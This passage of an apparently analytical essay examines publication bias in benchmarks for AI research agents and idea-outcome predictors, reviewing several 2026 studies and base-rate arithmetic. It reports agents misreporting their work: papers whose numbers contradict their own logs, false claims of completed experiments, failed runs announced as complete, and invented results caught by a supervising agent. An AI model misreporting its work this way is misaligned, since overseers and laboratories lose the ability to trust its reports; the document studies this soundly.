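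Their system combines a search agent, which looks for relevant earlier papers, with a version of GPT-4.1 that they fine-tuned on the 6,000 pairs. They ask it about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and count the answer as correct only if it picks the winner both times. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9 percent even with the search agent's help.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished ideas from a study in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas assigned to them. Wen and colleagues paired 35 of these ideas with their baselines and had 33 pairs left after dropping ties.

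| Test pairs | Number | System's accuracy | 95% interval | Vote of five experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All published pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% | 75–79% | Not tested |
| Published pairs on language processing | 45 | 64.4% | 50–77% | 48.9% |
| Unpublished pairs | 33 | 63.6% | 47–78% | Not tested |

### Whether publication bias explains the drop

The drop from 77 to 63.6 percent looks like an effect of publication bias. Published papers mostly contain new methods that beat their baselines, so a system trained on them might do well on other published papers and badly on ideas that nobody had selected for success. The unpublished ideas had gone through much less selection. One reviewer in the study by Si and colleagues wrote that an idea might not work or teach anyone anything, "in which case a paper might not even exist", but the researchers in that study wrote a paper whether or not the idea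 worked. There may have been a little selection, because only 43 of the 66 people who signed up finished, though all but one of the others left for personal reasons unrelated to the idea.

The middle row of the table is the main problem with this explanation. The unpublished ideas were all about prompting language models, so the closest comparison is with published pairs on language processing. The system's accuracy was almost the same on both, with 29 of 45 right on the published pairs and 21 of 33 on the unpublished ones. The drop therefore already appears between one set of published pairs and another.

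This comparison is also imperfect. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 published pairs as a challenging subset. Those pairs cover long inputs, alignment, reasoning, agents and efficiency, while the unpublished ideas cover bias, coding, safety, multilingual use, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. The pairs also differ in form, since every unpublished pair compares a new idea with its baseline, while a published pair can compare any two methods from the same paper.

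The unpublished set is also very small, with only 33 ideas. If the system's true accuracy on such ideas were 77 percent, it would get 21 or fewer right about 6 percent of the time. But the small samples don't rule out publication bias. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two language sets extends about 22 percentage points in either direction, so there could still be a fairly large effect.

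A change of topic can cause a much larger drop, even when all the ideas are published. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a small model trained on published language-processing results scored 77.1 percent on new pairs from the same field. It scored 45.7 percent on published pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The paper used the same scoring rule as Wen and colleagues, under which guessing at random on each answer would score 25 percent.

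A fairer test would use published and unpublished ideas on the same topics, each paired with its own baseline. Reliably detecting a 13-point difference would require a couple of hundred pairs of each kind. At about 100 hours of work per unpublished idea, the unpublished ideas alone would take roughly 20,000 hours.

### The newer method usually wins

Even if publication bias doesn't explain the drop, it could still help to explain the 77 percent. Researchers who propose a method usually report that it beats the baselines. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) measured this for one small class of methods, those that choose which columns of a dataset a model should use. In the 25 papers with a usable comparison, the new methods beat every baseline on an average of 78 percent of the datasets. This figure is somewhat generous, because when a paper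 reported several configurations, they counted the most favourable one. On the other hand, beating every baseline is harder than beating the single rival in a pair.

A predictor could exploit this pattern without understanding any of the ideas. Suppose that 70 percent of the test pairs include the paper's own method, and that this method wins 90 percent of those pairs. A system that always picked the paper's own method, and chose arbitrarily between the ideas in the remaining pairs, would score:

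0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78 percent

The two inputs are made up, but they aren't extreme, and the result is about what the system achieved.

The system would have to recognise which method was new. Wen and colleagues made this harder by removing dates and by taking each baseline's description from the paper that introduced it, rather than from a rival paper's brief summary. But GPT-4.1's training data probably covers many of the baselines and can't include a method published after the data ends, so unfamiliarity is a clue that a method is new.

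Wen and colleagues argue that there was no easy shortcut, because the same training raised an older model, GPT-3.5, only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems because GPT-3.5's training data ends in 2021. Many of the baselines would have been unfamiliar to it too, so the clue wouldn't have helped.

Wen and colleagues' recency test is better evidence. They divided the test pairs into those where the newer idea won, those where the older idea won, and those where the two appeared within three months of each other. A system that always picked the newer idea would be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second. They found that accuracy was not sensitive to which idea was newer, so their system can't be relying mainly on recency.

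The system may still use related clues. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest hundreds of superficial features that might explain the system's choices, and kept 289 that divided the test pairs reasonably evenly. On average, the system scored 81.3 percent when the feature favoured the winning idea and 68.5 percent when it favoured the losing one. One of the larger gaps was for emphasis on novel conceptual frameworks (81.6 against 61.2 percent), which resembles how people describe a new method. The system passed a similar test for bias towards entirely new ideas over incremental ones, but Wen and colleagues say they can't rule out that it uses some spurious features.

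The shortcut of always picking the new idea matters most for the 33 unpublished pairs, because each consists of a new idea and its baseline. Suppose that 21 of the new ideas had won. A system using the shortcut would get 21 pairs right, with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 percent. If only 12 had won, a second system could also get 21 right by recognising 8 of the 12 successes and 13 of the 21 failures. Only the second system would be useful to a laboratory, but both would score 63.6 percent. Reporting accuracy separately for the ideas that beat their baselines and those that didn't would distinguish the two systems.

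### Leaderboards contain losers that once won

Mule and colleagues measured how often the newer of two ideas wins. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods from many papers on the same benchmark. In their training data, the newer idea won in 57 percent of pairs and the older idea in 18 percent. In the other 25 percent, both ideas were from the same year.

The test set has 869 pairs. The newer idea won 482 of them, the older idea won 185, and 202 were from the same year. Always picking the newer idea, and choosing arbitrarily when the years matched, would therefore score about:

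(482 + 101) / 869 ≈ 67 percent

GPT-5 scored 61.1 percent without special training, worse than this simple rule. The small trained model scored 77.1 percent, only 10 points better than the rule.

This model relied on recency to some extent. It was right on 84.9 percent of the pairs where the newer idea won, 69.7 percent of those where the older one won, and 65.4 percent of those from the same year. It must also have learned something else, because a model that used only dates would have scored zero on the pairs where the older idea won.

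Another of their models often justified its choice by calling one idea more recent, even though the descriptions gave no dates. It scored 73.0 percent on pairs where the older idea won and 76.1 percent where the newer idea won, so its stated reason probably did not determine most of its answers.

Mule and colleagues argue that a preference for newer methods isn't a flaw, because newer methods tend to perform better. This is a good argument when both methods being compared are published, but the advantage of newer methods is partly a result of selection. A researcher whose method does worse than last year's often has no publishable result, so the method never reaches the leaderboard.

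When a laboratory is deciding what to try next, every candidate is newer than every baseline, and most candidates fail. A model that always backs the newer idea would do well on leaderboards, but it would have been right only about 2 to 5 percent of the time on the ideas that DeepScientist tested.

The losing methods on a leaderboard are also unusual failures. Most come from papers that proposed them, and many presumably had the best results at the time. A model can learn from them how good methods get overtaken, but little about ideas that never worked.

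### Failures from an agent's own search

Research agents produce more ordinary failures. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used logs from an agent that improves a program by repeatedly modifying its best solution so far and running the new version, which produces a tree of attempts. They took 1,000 pairs of attempts from earlier runs, each pair starting from the same solution, and asked models which attempt had led to the better result.

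Many of these attempts would never appear in a paper, but the way the agent searched still affects the labels. One attempt counts as better than another if it, or anything the agent later built on it, reached a higher score. The agent always builds on its best solution, so if two attempts are equally promising but one scores slightly higher at first by luck, the agent may improve that one twenty times and never return to the other. The lucky attempt will then be labeled as better. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this bias. A similar bias arises when a research group drops a student's idea after one bad week.

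They also left out pairs with nearly equal scores, to avoid labels that reflected only noise. Mule and colleagues also kept only pairs separated by a substantial gap. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can tell a better idea from a worse one, but many real ideas make almost no difference, and a model's accuracy on clear-cut pairs will overstate how well it sorts those ideas.

Individual models chose correctly between 64.7 and 67.4 percent of the time. Letting GPT-5 run pilot experiments for five minutes before it chose raised its accuracy from 64.7 to 78.5 percent, a much larger gain than switching models would have given. Four hours of experiments raised it to 84.0 percent.

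Better choices also improved the results of new searches. On 20 tasks where a score of 1 equals the best published result, the agent averaged 0.684 when it picked randomly from 15 candidate modifications at each step. It averaged 0.711 when a model picked for it, and 0.729 when the model could also run pilot experiments. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score gave 0.748, so the model with pilot experiments achieved about 70% of that gain over random picking.

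A model asked to choose the better of two ideas must pick one even if both would make the program worse. Its choice can't be a false positive in the usual sense, because it predicts only that one idea will do better than the other, not that it will succeed. This is enough for an agent that is going to run something anyway, but a laboratory deciding whether to start a project at all needs a prediction against the baseline.

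### Keeping the records of what failed

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models predict how much a change would improve on a fixed starting point. The researchers used 2,653 records of their own experiments on training and running language models. When Claude Opus 5 was given earlier records from the same project, the average rank correlation between its predictions and the results rose from 0.506 to 0.774, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

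In one project, having the records mattered more than the choice of model. The worst of 13 models with the records ranked the ideas slightly better than the best model without them.

One of their examples shows how a list of successes can mislead. The optimizer Muon and similar changes had mostly helped in four other projects, so a simple statistical method that averaged the most similar past results predicted that a variant of Muon would improve a fifth model. But that model's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without seeing any records, presumably because it noticed that Muon was already in the recipe.

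Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that laboratories should keep records of experiments that didn't improve performance. This seems right, but their experiment doesn't show how much the failures contributed, because the models received successes and failures together. Someone could measure this by removing the failures from the records and seeing how much worse the predictions became. Removing them would imitate the effect of publication bias fairly directly.

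### Creating failures on purpose

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models for ideas that would fail, instead of looking for existing failures. They started with a middling solution to each of eight small tasks from past competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. Three language models proposed changes to these solutions. For half the ideas, the prompt asked for a change that would improve the score, and for the other half, a change that would lower performance.

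The ideas meant to hurt performance had to be changes that a competent researcher might propose in good faith, so the prompt ruled out bugs and absurd settings. One idea was to remove common words such as "the" from the input to a program that identifies authors, and this did lower the program's score. The model that proposed each idea also wrote the code for it.

This produced 288 ideas, of which 269 had usable results. Five models then predicted the new score from the current code, its score and the proposed change.

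| Predicting model | R² | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

R² is the share of the variation in a model's predictions that a linear fit on the actual results explains. It measures how well the model separates better ideas from worse ones, and doesn't penalise it for making all its predictions too small, as every model did. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2.

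Accuracy also varied widely by task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. With differences this large, topic alone could explain the 13-point gap that Wen and colleagues found between two sets of ideas on different topics.

The models were often wrong about whether their own ideas would help. Fable 5.1's ideas for improving the score worked 88 percent of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62 percent, and Kimi K3's 52 percent. Some ideas meant to worsen the score improved it. GPT-6 Astra proposed much stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, to make the dog breed classifier worse. Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of more than one standard deviation, but the change improved the classifier by one standard deviation.

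### What a balanced sample can measure

Because the dataset contains many failures, it can be used to estimate a false-alarm rate as well as a hit rate. A model asked for an improvement in effect predicts that its idea will help, and a model asked for a harmful change predicts that its idea will hurt. Each model proposed 48 ideas of each kind, so the percentages that Bansal and colleagues report can be converted to approximate rates.

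| Proposing model | Meant to help, and helped | Meant to harm, but helped | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 15% | 86% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 15% | 81% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 27% | 66% | 40% |

For GPT-6 Astra, about 30 of the ideas meant to help actually helped, and so did 7 of the ideas meant to harm. It had therefore predicted success for 30 of the 37 ideas that worked, a hit rate of 81 percent, and for 18 of the 59 that didn't, a false-alarm rate of 31 percent.

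Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have similar hit rates, but GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate is more than twice as high. A test with only successful ideas would have made the two look almost equally good.

However, the mix of successes and failures is artificial. About 43 percent of all the ideas improved the score, mostly because Bansal and colleagues requested equal numbers of successes and failures. An accuracy of 82 percent on this mix doesn't carry over to a laboratory where one idea in twenty works, but one could estimate the accuracy there by reweighting the hit and false-alarm rates.

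Even the 52 to 88 percent success rates for ideas meant to help aren't natural base rates for research. The starting solutions were only average for their competitions, which left plenty to improve, and the changes didn't have to be new. One of the biggest gains came on a task of predicting whether an online request for a free pizza would succeed, where Fable 5.1 added a column showing whether the giver's username was known. That column nearly reveals whether the request succeeded.

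Deliberately harmful ideas may also be easier to spot than real dead ends. A researcher who pursues a dead end usually expects it to work, whereas a model asked for a harmful change proposes one that it predicts will fail, and other models may well predict the failure too. The roughly 47 ideas that were meant to help but didn't are more like real dead ends. Bansal and colleagues have released the data, so someone could check how often each model predicted success for these ideas. The sample would be small, but the false-alarm rate would be more relevant than one based on all the failures.

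Coding errors seem to be less of a problem here than in DeepScientist. In a separate test, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. But Bansal and colleagues ran each idea in the main dataset only once, and many changes had effects so small that chance could have decided whether they counted as improvements. The tasks are also much smaller than those in most machine learning research. Each run had to finish within 15 minutes, so an idea that needed a day of training to show its benefit would have counted as a failure.

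## Testing agents on questions with no published answer

Bansal and colleagues had to create failures because published papers contain so few. Another way to avoid relying on published findings is to give agents questions whose answers nobody has published. Researchers tried this in three ways in 2026, and only one used questions that might have no good answer.

### Shadowing two unpublished papers

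In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. They call this a *shadow evaluation* because the agent works on the same question as the original authors without seeing their paper. The original authors then grade the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

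One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect a change in the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 in API credits, a GPU budget and web access. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

This design is partly a response to a form of publication bias in tests of AI agents. A developer can send many AI-written papers to blind peer review and announce only the ones that are accepted. Kirgis and colleagues reported both of their main runs, as well as two pilot runs whose papers they thought too weak to show the authors.

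The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments with almost no help. The authors also said that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas, but the agents dropped those hypotheses after small, weak tests. On the question about tables, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called a "proof by example" fallacy.

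This is the opposite of the mistake that training on successful papers might encourage. If the original authors' detector works, the agent missed it, and persistence would have helped. The agent also had to write a paper and could not report that it had found nothing, so it turned its own failure into a claim about what is possible. Kirgis and colleagues accept that their design may have encouraged this.

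They found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. The agents usually started with an attractive claim and gave it up when the evidence went against it. A rerun of the question about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol, also ended in an openly reported negative result based on weak experiments. Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the grades were so low that a little bias wouldn't change the verdict.

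### What remains of the selection

Using an unpublished paper prevents contamination, which removes *M*, the help from memory, from the sum used earlier for FIRE-Bench. It leaves *A*, the advantage of a question known to have an answer, because each of the two questions had already led a group of people to write a paper.

The selection is a little weaker than in FIRE-Bench because the two papers had been submitted but not yet accepted, though this may not make much difference. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Conference reviewing is therefore a noisy filter, and much of the selection probably happens earlier, when researchers decide which projects to write up.

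Nguyen's objection to the agent's reasoning holds whether or not a detector exists, because six failed attempts don't show that a seventh would fail. Researchers could therefore use the same kind of grading on questions they had worked on and given up, judging whether the agent's evidence supports its conclusion. They would have to choose projects they had tested properly.

### Into the Unknown: directions nobody had tried

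In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to propose follow-ups to their own papers. Nearly all the scientists held current or former posts at US national laboratories. They proposed 15 directions in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each one, the agent gets the original paper with its code and data, a detailed description of the direction and the conditions for success. It then has to do the research and write a follow-up paper.

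Unlike in rediscovery tasks and shadow evaluations, nobody knew whether these directions would work. The scientists proposed work that was unpublished as far as they knew and that they thought would be publishable if done well. Lee and colleagues say that nobody had pursued it yet. Some selection remains, because the directions come from experts building on their own successful papers. But an expert's confidence is much weaker evidence that a direction works than a finished result is, and the experts Wen and colleagues tested did no better than chance at picking the better of two ideas.

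The tasks differ in what would count as a dead end. About half are exploratory, such as measuring how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. These will have some answer whatever the experiments show, though it may not be worth publishing. In one task, the agent tests whether a pattern in how people perceive colour differences follows the eye's three types of cone cell. It has to explain what its result implies, including whether other explanations fit equally well, so the task allows a negative answer.

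Other tasks set a target that might be unachievable. Full success on one requires cutting the number of random probes in a training method at least fivefold without losing accuracy. The scientist who reviewed this task added partial credit for smaller reductions, based partly on whether the paper establishes a principled limit on larger ones. This is a sensible way to reward a well-supported failure, but the benchmark's main score counts only papers that pass every item, so a paper proving that a fivefold cut is impossible would presumably still count as a failure.

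### What the 135 papers got wrong

Nine agents each attempted all 15 tasks, with no time limit. A valid paper has to be honest, complete and good enough to meet the scientist's conditions. None of the 135 papers was valid, and 114 failed the honesty check. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed that check, and how many had two of the most serious problems.

| Agent | Passed the integrity check | Numbers contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work |
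|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

None of the papers counted as valid, but that result partly reflects poor documentation. In 128 of them, required files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. These gaps make the papers harder to trust, but they are weak evidence about whether the research succeeded. The grader found that 83 papers missed the scientist's scientific targets, so many others failed for different reasons.

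GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, which could have biased the grades in favour of its own. To check the grading, Lee and colleagues asked scientists to criticise 3 papers on each task. The grader agreed with all 41 criticisms about failing to meet the goal, but a grader that found fault with everything would also have agreed with them.

Some of the behaviour that Lee and colleagues classify as a failure might be correct when the objective can't be achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to improve a model of the forces between atoms, but after many attempts its method still needed too much data and did worse than the baseline on all three new materials. It acknowledged this and wrote the paper. Lee and colleagues call this insufficient backtracking, which they found in 34 of the 64 runs they examined. They object to the agent abandoning the objective, not to negative findings. Nobody yet knows whether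 the objective was achievable. If it was, the agent should have tried something else, but if it wasn't, the agent did what a sensible researcher would do.

### Why 114 out of 135 is not a false-alarm rate

The share of papers that failed the integrity check, 84 percent, is not a false-alarm rate. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require knowing which of the 15 directions are dead ends, which nobody knows, and how many papers on those directions claimed success, which Lee and colleagues don't report.

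A paper can also fail the integrity check without claiming success. The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 papers. Such a mismatch could occur just as easily in a paper reporting a negative result. Even a false claim of completed work may only mean that the agent said it had run an experiment when it hadn't.

The failures could still cause false alarms, because an agent whose reported numbers don't match its own logs could report success even after its experiments had correctly shown that the idea failed. The agents also differed greatly, so a laboratory would have much more reason to trust a positive report from GPT-6 Astra than one from Kimi K3.

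Someone could get closer to a false-alarm rate by using the agents' published papers and logs to count how many of the 83 papers that missed the scientist's targets claimed to have met them. If 25 did, the agents would have falsely reported success in 30 percent of their failed attempts. This rate would still apply to attempts rather than directions, because a better agent might succeed where these failed.

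### TasteVal: paying for failed experiments

The third test gives agents problems on which improvement is certainly possible, but experiments that don't help use up some of their limited GPU time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. The model under test describes an experiment, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. Each run has 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Human experts work under the same conditions, with the same agent writing their code.

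The score is a *compute multiplier*, the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given result divided by the time the model needed. Suppose the expert took 40 hours to reach some score, and two models both reach it with the same eight-hour experiment. One model spent two hours on failed experiments first, and the other spent 12. Their multipliers are:

40 / (2 + 8) = 4

40 / (12 + 8) = 2

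A test that recorded only the final result would rate the two models equally. TasteVal therefore counts some of the effort that rediscovery tasks leave out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

None of the eight tasks has a null answer. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves and keep them secret. In an example they decided not to use, the agent must pick the best training text for a small language model from a large pool of unfiltered web pages. They require that a human expert can far exceed a simple baseline on every task within the 40 hours. They also have a person solve each task before they accept it, and they revise or discard tasks that fail their checks. The multiplier compares how quickly two researchers reached the same score, so it can only be measured on tasks where improvement is possible.

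TasteVal can therefore reward an agent for dropping a bad idea, but not for giving up on a problem that is itself bad. The rules even require the agent to keep working until it has used the whole GPU budget.

The transcripts do contain some evidence about false alarms on individual ideas. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for improvement. In TasteVal such a mistake wastes computing time, but it can't inflate the final score, which comes from test data the agent never sees.

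Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method and validation results on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Still, a clear measure of progress could plausibly double the multiplier, and researchers working on a new question often have to devise their own measure.

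### The three tests compared

| | Is the answer public? | Does anyone know that one exists? | Who chose the direction? | Do failures cost the agent anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations, in Kirgis and colleagues | No | Yes, the original authors had written a paper | The original authors chose the question, and the agent chose the approach | Indirectly, through the budget and deadline |
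| *Into the Unknown*, in Lee and colleagues | No | No, but a scientist thought the work publishable | A scientist | No, only the final submission counts |
| TasteVal, in Jaffe and Sherburn | No | Yes, an expert can beat the baseline | The designers chose the problem, and the agent chose the experiments | Yes, within each task |

All three keep the answer out of the agent's reach, but the other columns show that none of them both uses directions that might fail and counts failed attempts against the agent. Only Lee and colleagues use directions that might fail, and they don't penalize failed attempts. TasteVal does penalize them, but it guarantees that success is possible. In the shadow evaluations, the grade depended only on the paper, so failed attempts could hurt an agent only by leaving less of its budget for better ideas. Both agents there finished with more than half of their API budget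 unspent, so the limit can't have held them back much.

None of the three lets the agent decide which problem is worth working on. *rTaste* (2026) gives agents a starting paper and lets them choose what to test.

### Why the gap is not the size of the bias

Comparing scores across studies doesn't show how much choosing questions with known answers raises an agent's score. The best agent in FIRE-Bench averaged 46.7 out of 100, while no agent produced a valid paper in the study by Lee and colleagues. Subtracting one result from the other would put the effect at 46.7 points, but the same reasoning applied to TasteVal would suggest the opposite, since the best model there beat human experts on problems with no published solution.

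The grading method alone can produce a gap this large. GPT-6 Astra's papers passed 84 percent of the items in the rubrics that the scientists had approved for their directions. Four of its 15 papers would meet a standard that required 90 percent of the items on the scientist's success conditions, and none would if all the items were required. FIRE-Bench instead gives partial credit for each correct claim.

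The tasks also differ in field and difficulty. An agent in FIRE-Bench has to produce one finding about language models, whereas an agent in *Into the Unknown* has to write a whole paper, often in physics or chemistry. The agents differ too, since the FIRE-Bench scores come from 2025 models.

The same model can get very different results in two of these tests. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by Claude Opus 4.8, but all 15 of its papers failed the integrity check used by Lee and colleagues. This is partly because Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception in support of an attractive result, while the other check also covers careless mismatches between a paper and its code. Kirgis and colleagues had also told their main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five cases of invented or misrepresented results before they reached the final draft.

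Measuring the bias would require changing only the selection while keeping the field, agents and grading the same. The 15 directions from the national laboratories could eventually make this possible. If the scientists carried out all of them and nine worked, one could compare the agents' success rate on those nine, which is what a rediscovery benchmark would have measured, with their rate on all 15. The estimate would be rough with so few directions, and the scientists would have to report the six that failed.

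## How a rediscovery score could be corrected with base rates

Even before anyone carries out the 15 directions that Lee and colleagues collected, a laboratory can calculate how far an agent's success rate falls once failed directions count. The calculation requires the base rate, the agent's hit rate and its false-alarm rate, but a rediscovery benchmark provides at most the hit rate.

### From a hit rate to a yield

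Call the base rate *p*, the hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 directions picked at random from some population. Of these, 1,000*p* pay off, and the agent finds the result in a share *h* of them. The other 1,000(1 − *p*) are dead ends, and the agent reports a success on a share *f* of those. Dividing the true successes by 1,000 gives the yield, and dividing them by all the reported successes gives the share of reports that are true:

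Yield = *ph*

Attempts per true success = 1 / (*ph*)

True share of reported successes = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Take an invented agent with a hit rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

| Base rate | Attempts per true success | True share of reported successes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 50% | 4 | 83% |
| 5% | 40 | 21% |

The first row describes a rediscovery benchmark, where every direction works. In the last row, 50 of the 1,000 directions work and 950 are dead ends. The agent finds 25 of the 50 and reports 95 of the dead ends as successes. A laboratory that read the 50 percent hit rate as a forecast would expect 500 successes but get 120 reports, 95 of them false. A base rate of 5 percent is plausible, since DeepScientist had roughly that success rate on the ideas it tested properly.

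Ioannidis (2005) used the same formula for medical research in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, replaces *h*, and the significance level, usually 5 percent, replaces *f*. A reported finding is more likely true than false only if *ph* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. For the invented agent, this requires a base rate above one in six.

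*The Certainty Bound* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to whole fields. It estimates that research on candidate genes, which tests whether particular genes affect a trait, produced nearly five false positives for every true positive and needed about 100 studies per true discovery. By comparison, the invented agent makes 3.8 false reports per true one and needs 40 attempts per true discovery at a base rate of 5 percent.

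The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

Odds that a reported success is true = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *h* / *f*

The last factor measures how much the agent's report should change anyone's mind. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, point out that the top of such a ratio, here the hit rate, can't exceed 1, so most of the difference between good and bad evidence comes from the bottom, the false-alarm rate. Doubling the hypothetical agent's hit rate to 100 percent would raise the true share from 21 to 34 percent, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 percent would raise it to 72 percent.

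The strength of a test as evidence depends on the ratio between how often genuine findings pass it and how often spurious ones do. Some programs, for example, reconstruct what a person is seeing from brain activity. Suppose that 95 percent of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90 percent of spurious ones, which are mostly made up by an image generator. The ratio is then 1.06, so looking realistic is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. A harder test might ask whether the reconstruction identifies the right picture among 100. If genuine reconstructions passed 90 percent of the time and spurious ones 1 percent, the ratio would be 90. Someone who tried both tests only on genuine reconstructions would conclude that realism was the slightly better test.

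Agents' false-alarm rates could well be above 10 percent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models running in Claude Code, in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5 percent) ended with a message that the work was complete. This is a reason not to assume that *f* is small, although the figure can't be used directly in the formula, because claiming to have finished a task is different from claiming that an idea works.

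### When the agent chooses its own directions

So far the agent has pursued every direction it was given. Now suppose that it first looks through the 1,000 ideas and pursues only the promising ones. If it keeps 80 percent of the good ideas and 20 percent of the bad ones, it will pursue 40 good ideas and 190 bad ones. The base rate among the ideas it pursues is then:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17 percent

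With the same hit rate of 50 percent, the agent needs about 11.5 attempts per true success instead of 40. The success rate on known successes is 20 times the yield without a filter and just under six times with this one, so how much a rediscovery score exaggerates the yield depends on the agent's judgment.

The 80 and 20 percent are invented, and real filters may be worse. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested how well 12 language models judge the soundness of methods in machine learning proposals. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0 percent of the unsound proposals. A much stricter prompt cut this to 19.9 percent, but the models then recognised only 36.2 percent of the highly sound ones. A sound experiment can still find nothing, so the last two rows of this table only illustrate what filters with those error rates would do.

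| Filter | Good ideas kept | Bad ideas kept | Attempts per true success | True successes per 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 40 | 25 |
| Invented filter | 80% | 20% | 11.5 | 20 |
| Strict prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% | 23 | 9 |
| Ordinary prompt, at best | 100% | 74% | 30 | 25 |

A filter reduces the number of attempts but loses some discoveries. The strict prompt would reject nearly two thirds of the good ideas, which makes sense only if experiments take a lot of resources and new ideas are easy to generate.

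A filter that picks good ideas no more often than chance leaves the base rate unchanged. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Existing automated judges did little better than chance at picking which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher. A model the team trained on such ratings picked correctly 62 to 69 percent of the time in biology. The ratings are opinions rather than experimental results, so they don't show how either kind of judge would change the base rate.

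### Why a benchmark score is not a hit rate

F1 gives partial credit, so Claude Code's score of 46.7 on FIRE-Bench does not mean that it made 46.7 percent of the discoveries. Very different agents can have the same average. An agent that gets full marks on half the tasks and nothing on the rest has a hit rate of 50 percent. An agent that recovers half of every finding has a hit rate of either 0 or 100 percent, depending on whether half a finding counts as a success.

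To get a hit rate, a benchmark designer has to set a pass mark before seeing the results and count the tasks that meet it. The fraction of speedup recovered on the NanoGPT speedrun has to be converted in the same way. In ResearchGym, one in 15 runs beat the baseline, which is already a hit rate, though not a very precise one.

The precision that Wang and colleagues report isn't the true share of reported successes either, because FIRE-Bench has no dead ends. But unsupported claims lower that precision, which shows that agents can report the wrong finding on a good direction. The formula has no term for this error, so it overestimates the true share. If the invented agent made this error on 20 percent of good directions, 71 percent of its reports on a rediscovery benchmark would be true, rather than 100 percent. At a base rate of 5 percent, the true share would fall only from 21 to 19 percent,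 because dead ends would produce most of the false reports.

Taking the best of several runs causes another problem. Ioannidis worked out what happens when several teams study the same question and any of them can claim a finding. The same calculation applies to an agent that tries each direction three times and reports a success if any run seems to work. If the runs are independent, the rates become:

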